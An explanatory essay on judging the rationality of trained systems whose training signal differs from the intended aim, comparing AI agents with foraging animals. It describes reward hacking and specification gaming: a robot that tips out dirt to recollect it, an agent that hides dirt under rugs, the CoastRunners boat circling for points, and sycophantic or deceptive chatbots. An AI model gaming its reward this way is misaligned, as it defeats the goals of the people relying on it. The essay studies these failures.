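# Judging whether a learned system's outputs are rational when its training signal differs from its intended aim

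## What it means to call a machine's output rational

A learned system is a computer program, such as a chatbot, a game-playing program or the software in many robots, whose behaviour comes from training instead of rules a programmer wrote. Engineers train it by scoring what it does and adjusting it until the scores improve. People then use it for their own purposes, which the scores may reflect well, badly or hardly at all. When the scores don't match the purpose, an output can score well without serving the purpose, or serve the purpose and score badly, so whether it is rational depends on the aim used to judge it.

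Researchers have not agreed on which aim to use when judging whether a system is rational. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys the field and finds no unified definition of a rational agent. It also argues that language models, the programs behind chatbots, look irrational in tests because people evaluate them by metrics that differ from their training goals. This mismatch explains some bad results, but a model can also do poorly on its training goal or combine steps that would serve no goal. A low test score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

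### How a learned system gets its behaviour

A learned system contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which fix what output it gives for each input. Training begins with more or less arbitrary values. An algorithm then computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad by some chosen measure, works out for each parameter which direction of change would lower it, and moves all the parameters a small step that way. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, one update is

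θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ).

After many updates, the loss on the training examples is low. Reinforcement learning, the method behind many game-playing programs, replaces the loss with a reward, and the updates go towards higher values. Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers can neither fully predict nor fully control it.

Language models usually go through two rounds of training. In pre-training, the model assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, which is roughly the next word, and the loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.9 for the right token gives a loss of −ln 0.9, about 0.11, while a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so where the training text repeats a popular error, the model that predicts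 the error gets the lower loss. In the next round, which the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and his co-authors describe in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), human raters score the model's answers, a second model learns from those scores to predict ratings, and the predicted ratings become a reward for adjusting the first model. Raters can use this process to reward truthfulness, but also other qualities such as elegance or brevity.

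Loss, reward and rating are *training signals*, quantities used to adjust a system during learning. The *intended aim* is what designers, deployers or users want the system to achieve. These people may want different things. For example, a company may want long conversations while its customer wants a quick answer. After training, developers usually freeze the system's parameters. The system may then receive inputs unlike any of its training examples, and it often no longer receives the signal, as when a cleaning robot works in a customer's kitchen without earning points.

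### False, useless, irrational, arational

An old example shows how a machine's output can be false and useless without being irrational. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, imagine a clock whose owner carries it from California to Australia. The clock now shows the wrong time and is useless to its owner, but Russell and Norvig call it rational because it has no way to perceive that it has moved.

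An ideal rational agent does whatever it can expect to maximise a performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and whatever knowledge its makers built in. Rationality depends on expected success, so a bad result is weak evidence of irrationality. A man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door falling from an airliner has not acted irrationally. Outside observers set the performance measure, and the agent need not contain any representation of it. For example, a pocket calculator's square-root program does well by a measure of accuracy but contains no information about that measure.

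Hofweber and colleagues would instead call the clock *arational*, like a toaster, because no norms of rationality apply to it. They call something *irrational* only if it fails norms of rationality that do apply to it, as when someone believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not.

The disagreement stems from two senses of "rational". In the thin sense, which Hofweber and colleagues call deflationary, a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do, by whatever means. In the belief-based sense, which they call representational, a system is rational only if its behaviour arises in the right way from internal states, such as beliefs, that represent the world. Engineers mostly use the thin sense. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, a 2018 article on how the word moves between the study of people and the design of machines, says that people call an AI rational to the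 extent that its actions conform to their own desires and requirements. It also argues that agents which merely maximise a quantity should be called "ethical" rather than "rational", since a norm of maximising utility is already a moral theory. That step fails when the quantity is an arbitrary score, because maximising such a score does not make a system ethical.

### Good reasoning, consistent choice and success

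In a 2006 essay, the zoologist Alex Kacelnik sorted the meanings of "rational" by discipline. For philosophers and psychologists, a belief or action is PP-rational if it came about through good reasoning. For economists, an agent is E-rational if its choices are consistent with maximising a single quantity, its utility, whether or not that quantity is worth having. For biologists, behaviour is B-rational if it maximises an animal's genetic contribution to later generations in the circumstances in which its species evolved.

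Consistent choices are not always biologically adaptive. A moth that flew into every flame would be choosing consistently, but it would soon have no descendants. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, summarise the general result, reached by Kacelnik and two colleagues, that satisfying the economists' axioms is neither necessary nor sufficient for biologically adaptive behaviour.

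### Four standards and a consistency test

Kacelnik's scheme can be applied to machines by replacing natural selection with training. B-rationality becomes the *training standard*, which an output meets if it does well on the training signal under training conditions. The thin sense of "rational" becomes the *intended standard*, which an output meets if it serves the intended aim. Two more standards belong with good reasoning and the belief-based sense. An output meets the *own-aim standard* if it makes sense given the system's own goals and beliefs, if it has any. An output or internal state meets the *kind standard* if it satisfies the norms for things of its kind, so a false belief, for example, is faulty. E-rationality becomes a *consistency test*, which a system passes if its outputs fit together as the pursuit of any one aim.

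The own-aim standard is the hardest to apply because it requires first finding out what the system's aims are. Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, points out that to attribute a belief or desire to something is already to expect it to act rationally on that belief or desire. The judgment can therefore easily become circular, because an observer who infers a system's goal by assuming its behaviour is rational will find that the behaviour serves that goal. The judgment is informative only if some of the evidence about the goal comes from elsewhere, such as the system's behaviour in situations where different possible goals would lead to different actions.

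Hofweber and colleagues give the clearest example of a standard set by the kind of mental state being judged. A person can imagine being head chef at a French restaurant without doing anything wrong, even though it is untrue. If the person believes it, the belief is defective even if it brings confidence in the kitchen, because truth is the standard of correctness for belief.

### A cleaning robot, with numbers

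Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for each litre of dirt it collects. The room holds 5 litres, which take two hours to collect, and the robot's shift lasts eight hours. If the robot cleans the room once and parks, it earns 5 points. If it instead tips the dirt out after each round, which takes only a moment, and collects it again, it can fit in four rounds and earn 20 points. Russell and Norvig warn in a textbook footnote that an agent scored on dirt collected might bring in a fresh load every morning. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a paper on robots that treat their reward as uncertain evidence of what the designer meant, cites a version in which a vacuum cleaner ejects its own dust. The paper classes this as *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the training signal in a way that defeats the intended aim.

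A third robot, for comparison, spins in a corner for the whole shift.

| | Clean once | Tip out and collect again | Spin in a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training standard: points | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Intended standard: hours of clean floor | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Own-aim standard | depends on the robot's aims and beliefs | depends on the robot's aims and beliefs | depends on the robot's aims and beliefs |
| Kind standard | applies to any beliefs or reports | applies to any beliefs or reports | applies to any beliefs or reports |
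| Consistency test | passes | passes | passes |

By the training standard, tipping out is four times as good as cleaning without tipping out. The clause about training conditions matters because, if the engineers had locked the robot's hatch during training, no robot could have scored more than 5, and a robot that tipped out in a customer's house would be doing something the signal had never favoured.

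The intended standard ranks the two performances in the opposite order from the points, at least if the owner wants the floor to stay clean. An owner who checks only at the end of the shift will find a clean floor after either performance. The intended aim therefore needs to be stated as carefully as the points were.

Four different robots could all tip out the dirt in exactly the same way, and the own-aim standard treats each of them differently:

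- One has the goal of collecting as many litres as possible. Tipping out is the right plan for it, and cleaning once would throw away 15 litres.
- Another has the goal of a clean floor, and believes that the hatch empties into a bin outside. It acts sensibly on a false belief.
- Another has the same goal and knows that the dirt lands on the floor. This robot is irrational in the belief-based sense.
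- The last has neither goals nor beliefs, only a set of triggered movements, and is arational.

A film of one shift would not be enough to tell the two sorts of robot apart, but a further experiment might be. If the robots could see where the dirt lands, the second sort should stop and the first sort should carry on.

Tipping out dirt is a movement, and movements are neither true nor false, so the kind standard doesn't apply to it. But the robot may also keep a map of the room. If entries in the map amount to beliefs, then an entry that marks a dirty square as clean is faulty, no matter how many points it earned the robot. The same goes for a message on the robot's display that reports a dirty room as clean.

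Passing the consistency test means almost nothing unless someone limits in advance which aims count. Suppose a robot moves from the bedroom to the hall, then to the kitchen, then back to the bedroom, using one per cent of its battery on each move. It ends where it began with three per cent less charge. No ranking of the rooms makes sense of this, but a ranking of whole histories does if it puts going round in circles first. Similarly, the robot that spins in the corner all day perfectly maximises a utility function that equals 1 for that history and 0 for every other. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts the same observation about a creature that just twitches on the ground and still maximises some utility function. The spinning robot fails the test if aims may rank outcomes only by, say, the state of the floor or the litres in the tank.

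The spinning machine also scores zero by the training and intended standards, but calling it irrational is probably wrong. An observer could credit it with a goal of spinning only through the circular reasoning Chater describes, and a jammed wheel would explain the spinning just as well. "Broken" is the better word until there is evidence that the machine has an aim that spinning frustrates.

A trained agent has since done something similar to what the tipping robot did. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) simulated a room of 25 squares, four of them dirty, in which an agent can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The intended aim was to get dirt into the bin, but the training signal came from a sensor that counts the squares on which no dirt shows. Osei compared two hand-written policies over 20 layouts.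 The policy that always covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing, while the one that always delivered dirt averaged 23.9 on the sensor and put an average of 3.6 loads in the bin. Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor's reward for 500 episodes in a single layout. It finished with 23 on the sensor, having laid two rugs and delivered no dirt.

Points per litre favour the wrong behaviour by four to one, while Osei's sensor barely distinguishes between the two policies. But random exploration finds the rug far sooner, because laying it takes one action and a delivery takes many. A training signal can therefore lead to bad work simply by failing to distinguish it from good work.

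### Three ways for things to go wrong

Both cleaning robots are examples of *objective misspecification*, in which the training signal rewards something other than the intended aim. It happens with language models too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, without making them more accurate.

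*Goal misgeneralisation* can occur even when the training signal is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) defines it as the competent pursuit of an undesired goal that leads to good performance in training but bad performance in new situations. Suppose that every small loose object in the training rooms was dirt. A robot that learned to collect small loose objects would score perfectly there, but in a real bedroom it would also collect earrings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, attributes the problem to underspecification, which means that several goals fit the training data equally well and differ only on new data.

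A system that pursues the wrong goal in new conditions is still competent, unlike one that fails in the ordinary way. A robot that gets stuck on a thick carpet has lost its ability, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls capability misgeneralisation. The paper warns that the usual remedies for lost ability may do harm when the goal is wrong. For example, a robot that wrongly picks up earrings would find more of them if it had better eyesight.

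In *world-model misspecification* the fault lies in what the system can believe. None of the models of the world that it can represent matches the world. Economists had the idea first: *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) describes players whose set of possible theories leaves out the true one. Say that the hall is dirty on 80 per cent of visits and the bedroom on 20 per cent, but that the robot can represent only models in which every room has the same chance of dirt. If it visits both rooms equally often, its best-fitting model puts that chance at 50 per cent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, is then

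0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

for the hall, and the same for the bedroom. More visits in the same proportion will not shrink it. On the robot's beliefs an even split of its time is as good a plan as any, so it can go on neglecting the hall without a single error of reasoning.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this structure to chatbots that flatter or deceive, and concludes that such behaviour is rational given a flawed model of the world, rather than a mere error. Its mathematics assumes an agent that already has a utility function and a set of models. Whether the own-aim standard applies to a particular chatbot depends on whether the chatbot has either, which is an empirical question.

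## Animals whose behaviour was shaped by natural selection

Biologists who study how animals feed have to guess what an animal's choices maximise before they can say whether it chooses well. In theory the answer is inclusive fitness, the animal's contribution to later generations through its own offspring and those of its relatives. But nobody can use inclusive fitness to study a single meal, as Bateson (2010) points out in *Rational Choice Behavior*. A researcher would have to take hummingbirds that fed on one kind of flower, follow them for their whole lives and count their young. The bird can't use fitness to choose between flowers either, because its fitness doesn't change detectably from one flower to the next.

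Biologists therefore test a *currency*, a quantity that the animal can track while it feeds and that should correlate with fitness in the long run, such as energy gained per second. The best currency depends on the decision. For a small bird in winter, it might be the chance of surviving the night. Biologists start by assuming that behaviour ultimately maximises fitness, and Bateson acknowledges that the experiments don't test this assumption.

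### Walking or flying for food

A starling can forage on foot, which costs little energy and brings in food slowly, or on the wing, which costs more and brings in more. Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik (2001), in *To walk or to fly?*, made captive starlings choose between the two. They set the amount of flying that earned one food reward at eleven different values. At each value they titrated the walking, which means that they adjusted the amount of walking needed for a reward until the bird showed no preference. They then compared these indifference points with the predictions of three currencies. If a reward contains energy G and takes t seconds to earn, at a cost of c units of energy per second, the currencies are

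gross rate = G/t

net rate = (G − ct)/t

efficiency = G/(ct)

An invented example shows how the predictions differ. Suppose a reward contains 100 joules, flying uses 10 joules a second and walking uses 1. The table gives the walking time at which the two options are equally good under each currency.

| Flying time per reward | Gross rate | Net rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 20 seconds |
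| 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 9.1 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |

Gross rate leaves out the energy used in flying, so a second of flight counts the same as a second of walking. Efficiency includes the energy spent but not the time, so even a very long walk can be better than a flight. Net rate gives predictions close to those of gross rate when flights are short, and the same predictions as efficiency when the energy gained by flying only just replaces the energy spent. An experimenter who tested a single flight time could easily confuse two of the currencies. Across eleven flight times, the starlings' choices fitted net rate best, both in the numbers and in the general pattern.

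The same birds foraged for only a fraction of the time available, and none of the three currencies explained how much they rested. Bautista and his co-authors suggest that the risk from predators may differ between resting and foraging but hardly at all between walking and flying, so it would affect how much the birds rest but have little effect on how they forage. They also allow that the resting might be a by-product of the experiment, which made the effort per reward unnaturally predictable. Net rate is therefore a good account of the choice between walking and flying, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the starling's aim and judge the resting as lazy on that basis.

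### A third flower

Net rate values each option independently, so adding a third option shouldn't change an animal's preference between the other two. Hurly and Oseen (1999), in *Context-dependent, risk-sensitive foraging preferences in wild rufous hummingbirds*, found a case where it did. Three types of artificial flower all gave an average of 30 microlitres of sugar solution, but one gave a constant amount, another varied a little and the third varied a lot. The birds preferred the constant flower to either of the others when offered two types at a time, but preferred the slightly variable flower to the constant one when offered all three.

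The reversal violates *regularity*, the rule that adding an option can't increase the share of choices an existing option receives. Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002) report in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* that only four birds faced both kinds of choice, though all four shifted in the same direction. Bateson and her colleagues ran a larger test on 16 wild hummingbirds, offering a small helping of strong nectar and a large helping of weaker nectar, with or without a third flower that gave the smallest helping. Seven of the 16 birds broke regularity, six of them by choosing the large helping more often when the third flower was present. As a group, however, the birds ranked the flowers in the same order in both treatments, and that order matched the net energy each flower supplied. Bateson and her colleagues call the behaviour irrational in a limited sense and decline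 to call it maladaptive. A rule that compares options with one another might take less computation than one that values each separately, and do the bird little harm.

Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik offer a different explanation for results like these. They describe a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences form a cycle, but nobody would call her inconsistent, because her hunger has changed. Unlike a diner with a menu, an animal has to learn about each option by eating from it, so adding an option can change how hungry the animal is by the time of the test.

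Schuck-Paim and colleagues (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, tested whether hunger could explain apparently irrational choices in starlings. The birds chose between a larger, later meal and a smaller, sooner one. When these were the only options, birds given less extra food preferred the larger meal more strongly. The researchers then added one of two poor options, which differed in how well they fed the birds. In six birds, the preference shifted with the poor option on offer, as expected if hunger affected their choices. In six others, which got extra food to even out the difference, the researchers detected no shift. The shift in the first group was only borderline by the usual statistical test (p = 0.06), but it grew during each session as the difference in food eaten built up, as an effect of hunger should.

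Hunger explains the 1999 hummingbirds' choices less easily, since all three flowers gave the same average volume. Berg and Gigerenzer mention another possibility, that a poor option today may signal poor options tomorrow, and an animal that expects scarcity has reason to choose differently. But redescribing the options can make almost any choices look consistent, as it did for the robot that went round the rooms in a circle. The starling experiment avoids this problem because the researchers changed the birds' hunger directly and saw their preference change with it. No similar experiment supports the idea that the hummingbirds took the third flower as a sign of what they would find later.

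### Starlings that pay for company and for news

In another experiment, captive starlings had two feeding places, each of which ran down as the bird fed there and refilled when it visited the other. When the aviary beside one of them was empty, the birds used both places equally and switched at about the times that maximise food intake. When the aviary held a group of starlings, the birds fed more slowly next to the group and faster at the other place, and their overall intake fell by about 24 per cent. They still switched at the right times for the pace at which they were feeding.

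The starlings chose company over food, which was a bad choice if only food counts. In the wild, though, a lone starling has no neighbours to help it watch for hawks, so this tendency could easily save its life. In the laboratory there are no hawks, but the birds still put company first and get less food as a result. This explanation is plausible, although the feeding experiment alone can't show that starlings that stay with a flock live longer.

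The losses can be much larger. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave starlings a choice between two cues. One led to food 20 per cent of the time, and a signal showed at once whether food was coming. The other led to food 50 per cent of the time, with no useful signal. Either way the bird waited ten seconds, and nothing it did in the meantime affected whether food came. By the last sessions the starlings chose the informative option 99.9 per cent of the time. They kept choosing it when the researchers cut its chance of food to 10 per cent, which meant giving up 80 per cent of the food they could have had.

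Ignorance of the signals doesn't explain this preference, because when the researchers offered them side by side, the birds nearly always avoided the one that meant no food. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the preference suits a hunter, which can abandon a chase once it is clear that the prey will escape. Suppose a full chase takes ten seconds and the hunter gives up immediately when it learns that the prey will escape. With the informative prey, it completes only one chase in five and succeeds each time, so it catches one prey per ten seconds of pursuit. With the uninformative prey, it always pursues for the full ten seconds and succeeds half the time, so it catches one per twenty seconds. The birds in the cage can't save time by giving up, but they still have the preference. The argument also led to the prediction that the birds would stop favouring the informative option if the signal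 came only just before the outcome, and they did.

### Mechanisms and conditions

In his 2006 essay on the meanings of rationality, Kacelnik drew one lesson from work of this kind that natural selection produces mechanisms that need not include any intention to maximise fitness. A starling is disposed to stay with the flock because earlier starlings with that disposition left more descendants, not because it is trying to leave more itself.

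Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2020), in *Choosing fast and simply*, found that starlings tend to take whichever of two options they respond to faster when each appears alone. They also found that the birds don't work out a preference when they see the two together. Such a mechanism would suit an animal that meets its prey one at a time. So a bird's behaviour can be rational in the biologist's sense without any reasoning, and a bird that does well in one setting may be unable to notice that the setting has changed.

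Another lesson from Kacelnik is that "biologically rational" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the conditions over which success is measured. The starling that prefers to be in a flock is a failure if judged only in the cage, but a success if judged over the circumstances in which its species evolved. Those circumstances included mild and hard winters and places with many or few hawks, and nobody has a list of them with the right weights. A biologist who can choose the conditions after seeing the behaviour can therefore make almost any behaviour count as rational.

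The hunting argument depends on search time, which the calculation above leaves out. If the hunter must search for ten seconds before each encounter, it spends an average of twelve seconds on each informative prey and catches one in five, or one a minute. It spends twenty seconds on each uninformative prey and catches one in two, or one every forty seconds. Preferring the informative prey is then a mistake even in the wild. On these figures, the preference brings in more food only if each search takes less than about three and a third seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues get their general result by assuming that an animal ignores search time when it compares two options, which may well be true of starlings. But an animal may be wrong to ignore it, so the claim that the preference would maximise food needs evidence about how long starlings actually search.

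Such evidence is often missing. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, a study of biased choices in captive monkeys, argues that natural selection doesn't work by principles of coherence and that choices which look irrational can be adaptive. It leaves open whether the monkeys' biases also occur in the wild and how much they affect fitness there. Without that information, the argument supports only the possibility that these biases are adaptive.

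### Proper functions and the frog

The philosopher Ruth Millikan gave a more exact account of how history can set a standard, beginning with her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. Roughly, a thing has the *proper function* of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and their doing F helps explain why the copies exist. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts had offspring with hearts, so pumping is the proper function. A deformed heart that can't pump still has that function, which is why doctors can call it defective. Things can also have a proper function that very few of them ever perform, as sperm have the function of fertilising eggs.

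Millikan's account also narrows Kacelnik's conditions to those, however rare, that help explain how the mechanism's ancestors succeeded. Hawks, unlike cages, help explain why starlings keep together. But the account doesn't provide a way to weigh the relevant conditions against each other when a mechanism did well in some and badly in others.

Philosophers have mostly argued about proper functions by way of the frog. Certain nerve cells respond when something small and dark moves across a frog's view, and the frog snaps its tongue at it. Usually the thing is an insect. If an experimenter throws lead pellets past the frog, it snaps at those too and swallows them. Whether the frog has made an error depends on what the signal in its nervous system means, and there are at least three candidates:

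- If the signal means "fly", it is false of a pellet. It is also false of a beetle, which is odd, since a beetle feeds the frog just as well.
- If it means "food", it is false of the pellet and true of the beetle. This is close to Millikan's own view. She looks at the mechanisms that use the signal, the tongue and the gut, and asks what had to be there for their work to do the frog's ancestors any good.
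- If it means "small dark moving thing", it is true of all of them. Karen Neander, another philosopher who bases meaning on function, defended a reading of this kind, because these are the features that the frog's visual cells evolved to pick out. The frog that swallows a pellet has then seen correctly and been unlucky.

Jerry Fodor thought the dispute revealed a flaw in the whole approach. Small dark moving things were nearly always food around the ponds where frogs evolved, so the frogs that snapped at food were the same frogs that snapped at small dark things. Natural selection therefore can't have favoured snapping at one over snapping at the other. If the function of snapping is whatever it was selected for, that function is indeterminate between catching food and catching small dark things.

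Millikan's defenders can reply that the two properties played different causal roles even though they occurred together. A small dark thing with no nourishment in it would not have kept a frog alive, so being food explains the benefit and being dark doesn't. This reply rules out "fly" as the signal's meaning, since being a fly adds nothing to being food, but it doesn't rule out Neander's reading. Smallness and darkness explain how the frog came to detect its food, and without detection there would have been no benefit. Both facts are part of the frog's evolutionary history, so a philosopher has to decide whether the meaning of a signal depends on what produces it or on what uses it.

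Daniel Dennett accepts the indeterminacy. Ramana, Steve and John, in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, explain his view with the evolution of wings. Early wings may have helped with balance or with gathering seeds before they helped with gliding, and there was no exact moment at which gliding became their function. Describing them as aids to gliding gradually became more useful for predicting what the animal would do. In the frog's case, swallowing lead is bad for the animal on every reading. The readings disagree only about whether the fault lies in a false signal or in surroundings where a true signal no longer leads to food.

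Ramana and colleagues also discuss a different objection. Suppose that a freak event in a swamp assembled an exact molecular copy of a living man. The copy's heart would pump like anyone's, but it would have no ancestors, so on Millikan's account it would have no function and could never malfunction. Some philosophers accept this. John proposes instead that a thing has a purpose if the shortest way to describe its present structure is as the solution to an optimisation problem. A pile of driftwood whose pieces fit together into a perfect sphere would qualify even if the tide had left it there. Steve objects that a rock also has a short description, in terms of physics, without being for anything. John answers that the description should be short relative to what an observer already knows. Purpose then depends partly on the observer, which the appeal to structure was meant to avoid.

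### Good of its kind

Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot judge an individual by the kind of living thing it is. Thompson drew attention to sentences such as "the wolf hunts in packs", which describe how a kind of living thing lives and can be true even when most individuals don't fit them. The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies, for example, even though most mayflies die before they can breed. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot adds that such sentences supply norms when they say how members of the species feed, protect themselves and reproduce. A deer that can't run fast is defective, even if nothing ever chases it, but a blue tit without the blue patch on its head is merely unusual, provided that the patch plays no part in its life. Foot also argues that a human being who responds badly to the available reasons is defective in a comparable way.

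By this standard, the caged starling does nothing wrong, because keeping close to others is part of how starlings live. A starling that ignored the flock might eat better in the experiment and still be defective.

Fodor's objection doesn't at first apply to Foot, because she defines function as a part played in the life of the species as it now is, without appealing to selection. But a similar problem arises in describing that life, since "frogs snap at small dark things" and "frogs live on insects" are both true. Foot can answer that the second describes how frogs nourish themselves and the first describes only the means they use, so a frog full of lead has failed at something that matters in a frog's life. That answer seems right, and it is clearer than the one selection history gives.

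Foot's account has a harder problem with species that have more than one way of life. Among ruffs, a wading bird, most males fight for display grounds, but a few look like females and mate by stealth. If the norm is "the male ruff defends a display ground", the males that mate by stealth are defective, although they are well equipped for what they do. A defender of Foot can write a separate description for each type, but then needs a way to tell whether an odd individual is a bad example of its kind or a good example of a type not yet described. The obvious criterion is the number of descendants, which Foot had hoped to do without.

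### The person and the genes

A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so stinging does the bee itself no good. It is still a good bee by Foot's standard, and it may be rational by the biologist's, because the hive it defends contains relatives that carry copies of its genes. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich bases an argument about humans on this gap between what benefits an individual and what spreads its genes. Genes have "goals" only in the sense that some effects lead to more copies of them. Selection keeps whatever produced more copies on average in the past, and in humans this included a flexible ability to form and pursue plans. People can use that ability for ends that bring their genes no advantage.

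A couple who use contraception, for instance, get what they want and leave fewer descendants. If being rational meant maximising fitness, they would be making a mistake each time they used it. A taste for sugar and fat helped people survive scarcity and now harms many who would rather stay healthy. Stanovich concludes that a person's rationality depends on how well their actions serve their own goals, and that those who equate rational with adaptive put the spread of genes ahead of the person's goals without saying so. This is the own-aim standard described earlier. He accepts that the goals themselves can be criticised, since people can reflect on what they want and reject some of it.

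Evolution gave people many of their goals too, but where a goal came from doesn't settle whose it is. Fodor's objection matters here even though Stanovich measures people by their present goals and so seems not to need history. On Millikan's theory, a desire has its content because of its function, so if history leaves functions indeterminate, it leaves desires indeterminate as well. It would then be indeterminate whether the couple's desire is for sex or for children. The best reply is to look at what people do when they can have one without the other. People who take precautions against having children, and say why, provide evidence about their goals that frogs in a pond full of insects never provide.

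If a starling simply wants company, it makes no mistake by giving up a quarter of its food for company, even in a cage. If it wants safety and treats company as a sign of safety, it is acting on something like a false belief, and long experience of a place without hawks might change its behaviour. If it has neither wants nor beliefs, Stanovich's standard doesn't apply to it, and only the biologist's and Foot's standards are left.

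Stanovich later argued that human complexity also explains why people choose less consistently than animals do. In *Cognition and Rationality*, Zilhão describes one of the findings behind this claim. It comes from a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to divide a reward and the other accepts or gets nothing. Chimpanzees accepted almost any offer above zero, while people often turn down low offers as unfair. The chimpanzees did better as measured by the size of the reward, but it isn't clear that they did better by the players' own goals, because someone who cares about fairness may prefer nothing to an insulting share. Zilhão uses Kacelnik's distinctions to argue that Stanovich's explanation fails.

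The choices of simpler animals also count against it. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports on a worm about a millimetre long, with some 300 nerve cells. Given two attractive chemicals, the worms preferred one by about two to one. When the researchers added a third chemical, which attracted only about a tenth of the worms, the preference between the first two reversed, again by about two to one. The study traces these inconsistent choices to effects within single sensory neurons.

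## A racing-game agent that circled for points and never finished

Engineers know what a trained agent's training favoured because they wrote the reward down or took it ready-made, whereas biologists have to guess what a starling's choices maximise. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and used the game's own score as the reward. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players earn points for hitting targets along the route, and none for progress along the course itself.

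OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. The company had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to return just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

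### When circling pays

An invented course shows how this can happen. Suppose that each target is worth 10 points and that a boat racing to the finish hits 30 targets in 120 seconds, so it has 300 points when the race ends. Suppose also that a boat circling the lagoon hits three targets on each 10-second lap. The circling boat earns 3 points per second and passes 300 points after 100 seconds. After 120 seconds it has 360 points, 20 per cent more than the boat that finished.

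Whether circling beats finishing depends on how fast the targets come back. If a lap had to take 15 seconds, circling would earn 2 points a second and outscore finishing only in games longer than 150 seconds.

An obvious fix is to add a bonus for crossing the finish line. In a 120-second game, any bonus above 60 points makes finishing the better plan. In a five-minute game, the same bonus makes it best to circle for three minutes and then race, which is not what the designers wanted. Subtracting 4 points for every second until the boat finishes works better, since racing at once then gives a final score of −180, while circling for five minutes gives −300.

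DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which engineers add to make a task easier to learn. A shaping reward does not change which behaviour is best if it is potential-based, meaning that each position has a fixed value and the agent gains or loses the difference when it moves. If that value were distance along the course, a boat going in a circle would lose on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. According to OpenAI, however, the game did not reward progress separately, so there was no progress reward for the targets to support.

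### What the high score establishes

The agent did well by the training standard but failed by the intended one. Even its score doesn't show that it found the best possible strategy, since reinforcement learning often settles on something less. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, deliberately separates the two standards by giving agents a visible reward and scoring them on a different performance function. Two standard learning agents learned to optimise the visible reward quite well but did badly on the performance function wherever the two differed. The paper calls this failure expected, since the agents weren't built to handle the difference.

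Neither result shows that an agent has a goal of its own. Nobody told the boat what to aim for, and the trained network may or may not represent points. The agent might aim for a high score or for knocking over targets, or it might have no aims and just turn left whenever the screen looks a certain way.

Further tests could separate these possibilities. If the targets in the lagoon stopped reappearing, an agent that aims at targets should leave to look for others, while one that has only learned to turn in that spot should keep turning there. To test whether the agent aims at targets or at points, an experimenter could make some other object raise the score shown on the screen. OpenAI's account includes no such test, so the own-aim standard can't be applied here. The account does establish that this was objective misspecification rather than goal misgeneralisation, because the circling earned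 a high reward during training.

### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the total rewards it can expect under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

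J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In the invented boat race, let J₁ be the score and let J₂ be 1 if the boat finishes and 0 otherwise. Suppose policy π finishes with 300 points and policy π′ circles for 360 points without finishing. Switching from π to π′ raises J₁ but lowers J₂ from 1 to 0, so the pair (J₁, J₂) is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues also consider a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the stated reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, a choice of rooms that scores higher than another is never worth less to the owner. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers the second. In this example, rooms can safely be left out of the reward as long as together they are worth no more than any single room it counts.

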